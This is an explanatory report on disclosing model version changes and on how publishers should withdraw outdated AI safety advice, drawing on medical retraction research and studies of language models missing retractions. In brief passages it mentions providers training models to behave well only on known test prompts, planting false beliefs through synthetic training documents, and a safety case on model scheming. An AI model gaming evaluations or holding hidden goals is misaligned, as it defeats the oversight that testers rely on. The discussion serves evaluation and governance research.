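OpenAI published a detailed safety report on GPT-5 models it called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers who use GPT-5 in their own software can choose a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the report does not identify which dated version produced its results. An auditor who got a worse result than the one reported could not tell whether the report was wrong or the model had changed.

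General names are even less reliable. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A developer who tested it at the start and kept using the same name would have ended up with a different model. Anyone who checked DeepSeek's records could see the changes, but the name gave no sign of them.

Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard, because it names a fixed version and reports that it tested the final release of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its results on dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to look for danger, but it means not every number describes the released model.

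A stronger link is technically possible. Replicate, a company that runs models for other developers, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents. The code changes if the contents do, so a tester who records it can later check that the version is identical. Independent testing could also help, but six of the nine providers forbid benchmarking in their terms or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover it.

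The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score does not show that a provider secretly changed a model. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author checked them against the evidence without rescoring the providers, so some individual scores could be wrong. The zero in the last row is more reliable because the researchers looked for counterexamples before accepting it.

### When a change should lead to a notice

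Abraham and Bucknall argue that rules based on "material" changes are too vague, and propose three triggers instead.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large jump on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
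| Component | A change to a part such as the safety filter, standing instructions, search tools or routing | Disclose and log the change within a fixed period |

Suppose a company loosens its filter for chemistry questions without changing the model. The component trigger would require it to disclose the change. If the system then answered many more dangerous requests in a fixed safety test, the capability trigger would require a full evaluation. OpenAI's 2025 framework would require the company to reassess such a system only if it judged that, because of the change, its existing reports no longer reasonably applied.

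The proposal still needs specific thresholds, since Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. Providers could also train a model to behave the same on known test prompts while its behavior changed elsewhere. Rotating the prompts, or letting approved outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder. The component trigger needs no threshold and would be the easiest to adopt first, though companies may object that a detailed log of filter changes would help attackers. To address that, the log could give the date and purpose of each change without describing how the filter works.

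## Do readers and AI systems notice that advice has been withdrawn?

Many readers miss even a clear withdrawal notice. Medical researchers keep citing retracted trials, usually without mentioning the retraction, and some of those trials inform the guidelines that doctors follow. Language models also miss notices, and a search tool only partly solves the problem. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine and journal articles, so applying it to AI safety advice requires some inference.

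### From a retracted trial to a guideline

A systematic review often includes a meta-analysis. If one of the trials it pools is unsound, the error passes into the combined result. A guideline panel that relies on the review may never look at the trial itself.

The VITALITY study, by Xu and colleagues, measured how often this happens. The researchers checked about 82,000 citations of 1,330 retracted randomised trials from the Retraction Watch database, and found 847 systematic reviews that had included data from at least one. They could reproduce 3,902 of the reviews' meta-analyses from the published data, and recalculated each one without the retracted trials.

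| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect changed | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Both changed | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

These percentages don't match the raw counts because they adjust for single trials or reviews that account for many meta-analyses. For example, 392 of the 3,902 meta-analyses changed direction, a raw share of 10%.

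Xu and colleagues then looked for guidelines that had used the most distorted reviews. They found 68 reviews in which removing the retracted trials substantially changed at least one conclusion, and 157 guideline documents that drew on them. They counted a conclusion as changed if no trials remained after the removal, which may explain many of these cases. Every trial was retracted in 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses they had identified. Losing all the evidence for a treatment is serious, but it doesn't show that the treatment does the opposite of what the review reported.

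One chain led to a 2019 guideline on unexplained infertility. A 2014 review compared the drugs letrozole and clomiphene by the number of dominant egg follicles that patients developed. Its four trials together showed no clear difference, but the three that were not retracted showed slightly more follicles with letrozole. The guideline cited the review and advised against offering letrozole's class of drugs alone, on the grounds that these drugs had no benefit over clomiphene. That advice may still be right, since more follicles do not necessarily mean more pregnancies.

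A guideline can also cite a distorted review without using the distorted result. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery drew on a review in which 16 of the 19 trials behind one comparison have been retracted, but it did not use that comparison. Some recommendations in the 157 documents exposed to bad evidence may therefore be sound. The count leaves out guidelines in other languages and those that relied directly on discredited trials, as the European heart guideline did with DECREASE.

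Meta-analyses of few trials were the most vulnerable. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 trials as with 20 or more. Many AI safety recommendations rest on only one or two experiments, so a single unsound result could damage them more.

### Citations before and after the retraction

Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) came out after the earliest retraction among their trials. When the other 523 were published, there was no notice to find. Some of the 324 teams may also have finished their work before the retraction and been awaiting publication. Xu and colleagues' article does not divide the 157 guidelines in this way, so it can't show how many panels overlooked an existing notice.

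*Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites an analysis of open-access medical papers that found almost 50,000 citations of retracted publications, about 13,000 of them made after the retraction. It also reports that over 94% of post-retraction citations in biomedicine do not mention the retraction. A researcher may cite a retracted paper for a good reason, such as to explain why a review excluded it, but would normally mention the retraction when doing so.

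Continued citation does not prove that a notice had no effect, because the article might have been cited even more without it. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that 238 of 792 articles had more citations after retraction than before. But an article retracted soon after publication has little time to collect citations beforehand.

Comparing papers that carry notices with papers that don't is more informative. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint that examined citations of 172 papers by one nutrition researcher. Critics had reported all of them to journals in 2019. The journals retracted 23, attached other notices to 79 and left 70 unmarked. Citations of the marked and unmarked papers rose and fell in much the same way. The notices appeared five years after publication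 on average, when citations were near their peak, so the papers were probably already established in the literature. One researcher's work may not be typical, although 65 journals had published it.

Publicity can help readers notice a retraction, but few withdrawn recommendations will ever be as well known as the paper that linked vaccination to autism. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* examined works that cited that paper. Between 2005 and 2010, after a partial retraction, 38% of citing works mentioned the partial retraction. In 2018, eight years after the full retraction, 54 of 61 citing works mentioned one of the retractions.

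There is less evidence from computing. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that 76 of 120 retracted papers were still being cited at least a year after retraction. About 82% of the official versions were clearly labeled as retracted, but copies on university websites and elsewhere may not be. The TestJack paper treated SWE-bench Verified as standard months after OpenAI had advised against it, but this is only one example for AI benchmarks, and the authors may have known about the advice and disagreed.

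### Do models know which guideline is current?

People increasingly ask a language model for advice instead of opening the original page. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could distinguish current medical guidelines from earlier ones. They collected 721 differences between a current guideline and an earlier one from the same organisation and turned each into a multiple-choice question. One option matched the current guideline, one matched the old guideline, two matched neither, and the last was "I don't know". Each question gave the year of the relevant guideline.

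The table shows five of the 14 models. The rest of their answers matched neither guideline or were unusable.

| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma-27B (a medical model) | 53.7% | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% |

GPT-4o gave the fewest outdated answers mainly because it often declined to choose. When it picked the current or the old answer, it picked the old one 14% of the time, close to GPT-5's 18%.

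Models did worse on newer guidelines. Their accuracy declined gradually over the years before their training data ended, rather than dropping sharply at that date. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in the training data because fewer people have had time to cite it.

The models were even worse at recalling old advice when asked for it. Their accuracy on earlier guidelines was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. This is less dangerous for a patient who wants today's advice, but it matters to anyone judging whether a past decision was reasonable at the time.

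In a further test, the researchers asked five models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5's answers did this in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1's in 1.8%, and the other three models' in none. This standard is very demanding because each case involves 54 answers. If one wrong answer is enough to fail a case, a model that gets each answer right 95% of the time would pass only about 6% of cases.

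An earlier study, *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), tested eight models on 512 medical questions on which Cochrane had changed its conclusion. The models gave the outdated answer between 32% and 41% of the time. This is less alarming than it looks, because random guessing among the three allowed answers (supported, refuted or not enough information) would have produced the outdated one 33% of the time. The scores mostly show that the models could not answer these questions well.

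In the study by Vladika and colleagues, the models' explanations are better evidence that old findings persist, because they often referred to reviews many years out of date. The researchers also searched the public training data of one model, OLMo 2, and found that the titles of older reviews generally appeared more often than those of newer ones. Both studies tested models that have since been overtaken, and current ones may do better.

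### Can chatbots recognise a retracted paper?

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models, without internet access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. All the papers had attracted a lot of public attention, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and a version of DeepSeek R1 12%. Even when a model was right, it often gave a wrong explanation or invented details of the retraction notice.

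Given only titles and abstracts, the models rarely mistook a sound paper for a retracted one, doing so 28 times in nearly 49,000 usable answers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes another test in which such errors were much more common. Researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of references that included retracted and valid papers by a German scientist with a very large number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of the scientist's valid ones, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people with the same surname and initial. The chatbots may have relied partly on the scientist's reputation instead of the status of each paper.

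Tools that can search do not reliably find the notice either. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it was retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed for scientific research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any paper. That is a strict test, but the tools also included retracted papers in topic overviews without a warning in between two and eight of the 15 cases.

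A tool may also avoid retracted papers only because it fails to find them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with one question from each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, which increased its use of retracted papers.

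### Why a notice on a separate page may not reach a model

A language model does not store a list of the pages it trained on, so nobody can later mark one as withdrawn. If a page and its withdrawal notice are separate documents, training may not connect them.

Suppose a publisher advises checking chat models with the Alder test, an invented example, and later posts a notice on another page that reads "Recommendation 7 is no longer in force". A person can follow the link and see what Recommendation 7 was. A model trained on both pages may not have learned that the notice refers to the Alder test, because the notice doesn't name it. The notice may also have come out after the model's training data ended, or it may appear only once while dozens of websites repeat the original advice.

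Thelwall's results are consistent with this explanation. The models' training data probably included several reports of such prominent retractions, but the models could seldom connect these reports with a title and abstract. Many of their wrong answers stated only that the provided text gave no sign of a retraction.

A model may keep using a claim it learned in training even after a general warning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 artificial documents that treated a false statement as true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The model then used the false temperature in related tasks. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense reduced the effect only slightly. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed also made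 little difference, but stating the claim more clearly and consistently strengthened the effect.

If models learn withdrawn advice in a similar way, one official notice may not outweigh many copies of the original. This is an inference, because the experiment used invented facts and concentrated training on a single claim. The method also worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Outdated safety advice is usually plausible, so that weakness would matter less.

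### Labels, databases, search and alerts

Putting the retraction label in the text looks promising, but the evidence is very limited. Thelwall's set of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the three models identified the retraction in eight of nine answers. The label was in their input, so this does not show that they could recall the retraction from training.

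Publishers can also record a document's status as data, so that a search tool can remove or flag it before a model reads it. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a simple test of this approach. In June 2025, the search tool Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers without mentioning the retractions. The company then added retraction data from publishers, other data providers, its own web searches and Retraction Watch. In August, the tool cited only five of the same papers. The improvement is large, but the test involved one tool, had no comparison group and can't show which source of data helped most.

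Retraction databases have gaps because people have to compile them by hand, and publishers use labels such as "erratum" and "expression of concern" inconsistently. These databases also don't cover the company blog posts and government web pages where much AI safety advice appears.

A model that searches when asked a question can find a withdrawal notice published after its training. In Guan and colleagues' test, one set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, but another lowered it to 76.6%. The starting figure is higher than in their main test, so only the changes are comparable. In one failure, the model answered wrongly after retrieving both the right guideline and other documents that may have conflicted with it. *DRNoise* (2026) found that a single plausible document with a false conclusion could mislead AI research agents, even when the available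 records contained the right answer. An old recommendation with no withdrawal notice could mislead them in the same way.

Another approach is to alert people who have already used the work. *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, tested this in a randomised trial of almost 16,000 retracted articles. For half of them, an automated system called RetractoBot emailed authors who had cited the article, delivering 246,749 emails in early 2024. Over a year of follow-up, articles in both groups received new citations at almost the same rate.

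Of the 15,667 recipients who answered a survey question, 81% had not known about any of the retractions listed in their email. But the trial counted new citations by anyone, and many probably came from authors who had never cited the article before and so received no email. The result also does not show whether recipients corrected their existing work. Such corrections may matter more than new citations when an AI safety test is withdrawn, because developers who have already relied on the test need to recheck their models.

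## What should a withdrawal notice contain, and who should issue it?

A withdrawal notice should tell people who have already followed the advice what to do next. Developers need to know which systems the change affects and whether to revisit past decisions, so a "withdrawn" label alone is not enough. Journals have detailed rules for announcing retractions, but these cover only about half of what a developer would need. The original publisher is usually best placed to issue the notice, but it may have reasons not to, so someone else needs to be able to issue it instead.

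### Ten fields

Two organisations publish widely used rules for journals. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors on when to retract an article. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American body that sets standards for publishers and libraries, advises on how to announce the decision. The table lists the fields that a withdrawal notice for AI safety advice needs and compares them with NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024).

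| Field | What the publisher should write | NISO's rule for retraction notices |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and version | The exact words, the number and the version of the document | Title of the article and a link to it are essential |
| New status | Superseded, deprecated, withdrawn, retracted or reversed | Type of notice is essential |
| Date | When the change takes effect, and when the next review is due | Publication date is essential |
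| Reason | Unsound from the start, overturned by new evidence, overtaken by new models, or a change of policy | Recommended |
| Evidence | The studies or tests behind the decision, with dates and model versions | No separate field |
| Scope | The models and uses that the change covers | No field |
| What still holds | Related recommendations that remain in force | No field |
| What to do instead | An alternative, or a statement that there is none | No field |
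| Existing systems | What to recheck, change or leave alone | No field |
| Contact | Who issued the notice and who answers questions | Publisher is essential, author recommended |

NISO lets a notice omit the reason for a retraction because the law may prevent the publisher from sharing it. For example, a journal may need a university's consent to report a finding of misconduct. But notices without reasons frustrate readers. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that some notices state only that the journal has retracted the paper. For AI safety advice, the reason should be compulsory because developers need it to know which old decisions to recheck.

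The rows with no matching field in NISO's standard reflect a difference between articles and advice. A reader of a retracted article mainly needs to stop relying on its findings, but someone who followed a recommendation may have built a product around it. OpenAI's February 2026 post on SWE-bench Verified explained the benchmark's faults well but gave developers no advice about their old scores.

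NISO adds that COPE discourages partial retractions, because readers struggle to tell which parts of the article they can still trust. Withdrawing one recommendation and keeping the rest should cause less confusion, because a publisher can number its recommendations and give each its own status, whereas findings in an article often depend on one another. Listing the recommendations that still hold should remove most of the remaining doubt. If a publisher can't separate the sound recommendations from the unsound ones, it should withdraw the whole document.

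The position of the notice also matters. Under NISO's standard, the publisher adds "RETRACTED:" to the start of the article's title, puts the retraction date on the first page and in a header that runs through the file, and links the article and the notice to each other. A running header would have warned doctors who turned straight to the beta-blocker table in the European heart guideline. Publishers of AI advice could also print the new status beside the recommendation. Repeating the recommendation's wording in the notice would help search tools and language models connect it to the recommendation.

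Other documents may depend on the withdrawn one. NISO asks publishers, where feasible, to inform the people responsible for works that rely heavily on a retracted article, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance on Expressions of Concern*, COPE's criteria for retraction now cover reviews whose conclusions rely on retracted work. NISO's standard relies on COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), which COPE replaced about 14 months after NISO approved the standard.

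### A sample notice

The notice below is an illustration. The publisher, its guide and the recommendation numbers are invented, but the evidence is real and comes from the research on C4's blocklist.

| Field | Illustrative notice |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and version | *Guide to Preparing Training Data*, version 1.2, Recommendation 4: "Remove every web page that contains a word on the blocklist." |
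| New status | Reversed. We now recommend against this practice. |
| Date | 5 December 2026. Next review by 5 December 2027, or sooner if someone directly tests the effect on users. |
| Reason | Unsound from the start. We recommended the list without checking what it removed. |
| Evidence | Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that a blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English from C4, but 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Many removed pages were harmless. The researchers did not train models to measure the effect on users. |
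| Scope | General web text for training language models. This notice does not cover image generators, or lists of technical terms for removing weapons-related knowledge. |
| What still holds | Recommendation 5 (remove child sexual abuse material) and Recommendation 6 (remove weapons-related technical knowledge). |
| What to do instead | Do not drop a page only because it contains a listed word. To make a chatbot less toxic, compare finished models trained with and without a filter. |
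| Existing systems | You do not need to take a model offline for this reason alone. Test how well it handles the dialects and topics that the list removed most, and record the filter in its documentation. Do not reuse the filtered dataset for a new model. |
| Contact | The guide's editor, [name and email address]. |

The scope field matters most here. The experiment that best supports removing weapons-related biology also used a blocklist, made up of technical terms. A developer who read only "we no longer recommend blocklists" might drop a useful safeguard along with a bad one.

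In the notice, the publisher also admits that nobody has shown how much the filter harmed users. The publisher can still reverse the advice, because the filter removed a lot of harmless text and developers lose little by no longer using it. But the missing evidence is a good reason not to tell developers to scrap every model trained on filtered data.

### Advice with an expiry date

A publisher can make withdrawal easier by stating from the start what would make the advice out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that AI standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Their example is ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to handle and create images. An audit standard written for the original product would have missed much of what the later one could do.

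Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, face the same problem. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that an aircraft's software stays frozen after certification, but an AI company may update its model without telling the businesses that use it. Each update can invalidate the evidence in a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues recommend tracking evidence across versions and producing it again as the system changes.

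*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date, a record of the exact system tested and a list of what the evidence depends on. A change would then invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds, and a check on the company's server blocks any refund above a limit, whatever the model writes. Replacing the model would invalidate tests of how often the agent obeys a fraudster's instructions, but not a test of the server's limit. Srivastava has not yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

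The list of dependencies matters more than the expiry date when models improve quickly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers were concerned that developers work to improve some of those abilities because they make a model more useful. They recommended that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

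Recommendations could include the same information. A laboratory that advises skipping a weapons test for small models could add: "This assumes that no small model gives useful help. Stop following it if one does." Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) did not agree on how often to update models of AI risk, but generally agreed that new evidence, and not only a calendar, should trigger updates. The report's example triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption.

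### When to suspend advice

Evidence against a recommendation often builds up before anyone can prove it does harm. In the meantime, a publisher can suspend the recommendation by advising people not to follow it until a review is finished.

Let p be the probability that the advice is now harmful. Suppose that following it until the end of the review brings a benefit B if it is sound and costs H if it is harmful. The expected value of following it is

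(1 − p) × B − p × H

This falls below zero, and the publisher should suspend the advice, when

p > B ÷ (B + H)

If the harm would be three times the benefit (H = 3B), the threshold is B ÷ 4B, or 25%. A publisher should therefore suspend advice that it thinks is probably sound but has a 30% chance of being harmful. The threshold falls as the harm grows relative to the benefit. If trusting delimiters to stop prompt injection could cost a bank 99 times what it saves, the threshold is a 1% chance that the trust is misplaced.

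People who already follow the advice may have to pay to stop, for example by retesting a product. If switching costs C, they should stop when

p > (B + C) ÷ (B + H)

With H = 3B and a switching cost of half the benefit, the threshold rises to 1.5 ÷ 4, or 37.5%. At a 30% chance of harm, new users should not adopt the advice, but existing users should keep following it during the review. A single notice can include both instructions. NICE's guidance on the balloon device for caesareans made the same distinction between new and existing users.

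The burden of switching matters less if the review will be long, because users bear it only once, while the benefit and harm grow with time. If the review in this example took twice as long, the threshold for existing users would fall to about 31%.

When applying the rule, a publisher should measure benefit and harm against what people would do without the advice. If developers would replace a flawed weapons test with no test at all, suspending the test could make things worse. Because advice can also be useless without being harmful, the publisher should compare the probability of harm, multiplied by H, with the probability that the advice is sound, multiplied by B. With H = 3B, it should suspend the advice for new users once harm is more than a third as likely as benefit.

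All of these numbers are estimates that people will disagree about. Still, the rule shows why waiting for proof of harm is usually a mistake. It also counts only losses to the people who follow the advice, so a publisher's embarrassment does not belong in C.

### Interim warnings

Journals can issue a notice called an expression of concern. Retraction Watch reports that COPE recommends one when concerns are credible enough to warn readers but editors can't yet decide whether to correct or retract the article. Editors should publish it if the investigation will take, for example, several months.

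These warnings can become a way to avoid a decision. Retraction Watch's *When — and how — should journals flag papers that don’t quite meet retraction criteria?* (2018) noted that they can stay in place indefinitely, leaving researchers unsure what to make of a paper. The warning on the European heart guideline was still in place eight years after its replacement came out. NISO's standard allows a permanent warning if a concern can't be resolved, but recommends that editors say so if they don't plan to follow it up.

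An interim warning about AI safety advice should name the affected recommendation, give separate instructions to new and existing users, and set a deadline for the review. For a hypothetical chemistry test called Alder, the warning might read: "We are reviewing this recommendation until 1 March 2027. Do not adopt the test for new models. If you already use it, continue, but do not treat a pass as proof of safety."

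If the deadline passes without a decision, the recommendation should lapse. Sound advice could lapse this way, but the publisher can prevent that by posting a dated, one-line decision. Without this default, the publisher loses nothing by ignoring the deadline, and readers bear the risk of relying on outdated advice.

### Who should issue the notice

No one is generally responsible for retiring AI safety advice. Manheim and colleagues complain that no group can currently decide when people should ignore an obsolete proposal. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find the same uncertainty about who should set standards for advanced AI. There are four main candidates for the job of withdrawing advice.

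| Issuer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original author or publisher | Knows what the advice was meant to cover and can usually edit the page | May prefer to hide a mistake, or may no longer exist |
| Independent body | Can judge advice from many publishers | Cannot edit their pages, and companies may gain influence over it |
| Regulator | Can require publishers to act | Often slow, and its priorities can change with the government |
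| Shared registry | Gives people and software one place to check | Records decisions but does not make them |

The original publisher should normally issue the notice first, because only it can mark the page that people will find. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) give the final decision on a retraction to the journal's editor rather than its publisher, to limit the influence of business interests, except when the editor has a conflict of interest. A company could likewise leave the decision to a named editor of its safety guidance who works outside the teams that sell its products. That editor would still depend on the company for a salary, so this protection is weaker than a journal's.

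Manheim and colleagues propose an independent board for AI audit standards, modelled partly on the US accounting standards board, which issues guidance as new questions arise. They think such a board could adapt faster than a government agency. Their proposal concerns audits, but a board could also review safety advice. They concede that its funding and structure are unsettled and that creating a board would not by itself prevent industry capture. Mueller (2025) also warns that AI standards are non-binding and vulnerable to capture, but argues that careful institutional design and government support can manage these problems.

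A regulator would be more useful for requiring notices than for writing them. It could require a company to mark the relevant page as withdrawn within a fixed period of withdrawing the advice, without having to judge every technical dispute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that customers, investors and insurers could press companies to follow auditing standards before formal requirements exist. They could press for withdrawal notices too, for example by asking a company which of its safety recommendations have changed in the past year.

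A registry would help people who never visit the original page. Lee and colleagues describe one for safety cases, in which government bodies could store verified versions and trace changes. A registry of advice would need to show when someone last checked each entry, because both people and machines may take a missing label to mean there is no problem, as NISO warns about its own labels.

Under the best arrangement, anyone could report a problem to the publisher, which would have perhaps 30 days to respond. If the publisher did nothing, an independent body could review the advice and post its own notice in the registry, clearly labelled as an outside judgement. The publisher could add a reply. This resembles the proposed procedure for retiring benchmarks.

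### Objections to formal withdrawal

Readers could start ignoring notices if they receive too many. Publishers can issue fewer by reserving them for changes in what people should do and listing corrected links and clearer wording in a change log. That may still leave too many, since most of NICE's changes to its COVID-19 recommendations were major. Publishers could also alert only the people who have said they use the affected recommendation. For now, too little notice looks like the bigger problem, because most researchers who answered RetractoBot's survey had not known that they had cited retracted papers.

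Company lawyers may fear that a notice will serve as an admission in court. The risk depends on the case and the country, but a publisher can limit it by reporting what a test found without discussing who was to blame. Leaving advice online after learning it is dangerous may carry legal risks too. If lawyers block part of the explanation, the publisher should say in the notice that it has withheld something, so that readers don't assume the stated reason is complete.

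Loss of face is harder to remove. COPE emphasises that a retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors, but many people still see it as a punishment. Making withdrawal routine helps. EASE, an association of science editors, offers a standard form with tick boxes for who is retracting an article and why. If every recommendation came with a review date, withdrawing one would look less like an admission of fault. Nicholas Carlini's notice that his own 2018 advice was out of date shows that an author can withdraw advice in a sentence, and it probably made him look more careful.

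A publisher that acts quickly will sometimes withdraw good advice. Suspending it is safer than reversing it, because the publisher does not have to claim that the practice is harmful. The cost of switching also gives a reason not to change direction with every new study. Suppose returning to suspended advice costs as much as leaving it did. Users who have stopped should then resume only when

p < (B − C) ÷ (B + H)

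With the earlier numbers, that is 12.5%. Existing users would stop above 37.5%, resume below 12.5%, and change nothing in between.

Some documents have no one left to withdraw them. NISO found no good solution for journals that close without leaving anyone in charge, because there may be no way to create a notice. An expiry date in the original text, like the one in WHO's COVID-19 guideline, is the best protection because it also appears in downloaded copies. For advice already published without one, a registry entry by an outside body is probably the best option.

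The most serious worry is that companies will use formal notices to make withdrawals of convenience look scientific. Manheim and colleagues warn that companies' internal audits can turn into "safety-washing", an appearance of safety without the substance, and a well-designed withdrawal form could be misused in the same way. The form can't stop a company from lying, but it can make a false claim easier to check. A company that cites evidence would have to give the test, its date and the model version, so outsiders could see whether the evidence came before the decision. If the real reason is cost or competition, the company should choose "a change of policy" and state whether it still thinks the advice is right for others.

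Outsiders could also ask the company what evidence would persuade it to restore the recommendation. If it withdrew the advice because of a failed test, it should be able to describe a result that would change its mind. If it can't name one, the withdrawal was probably a policy decision.
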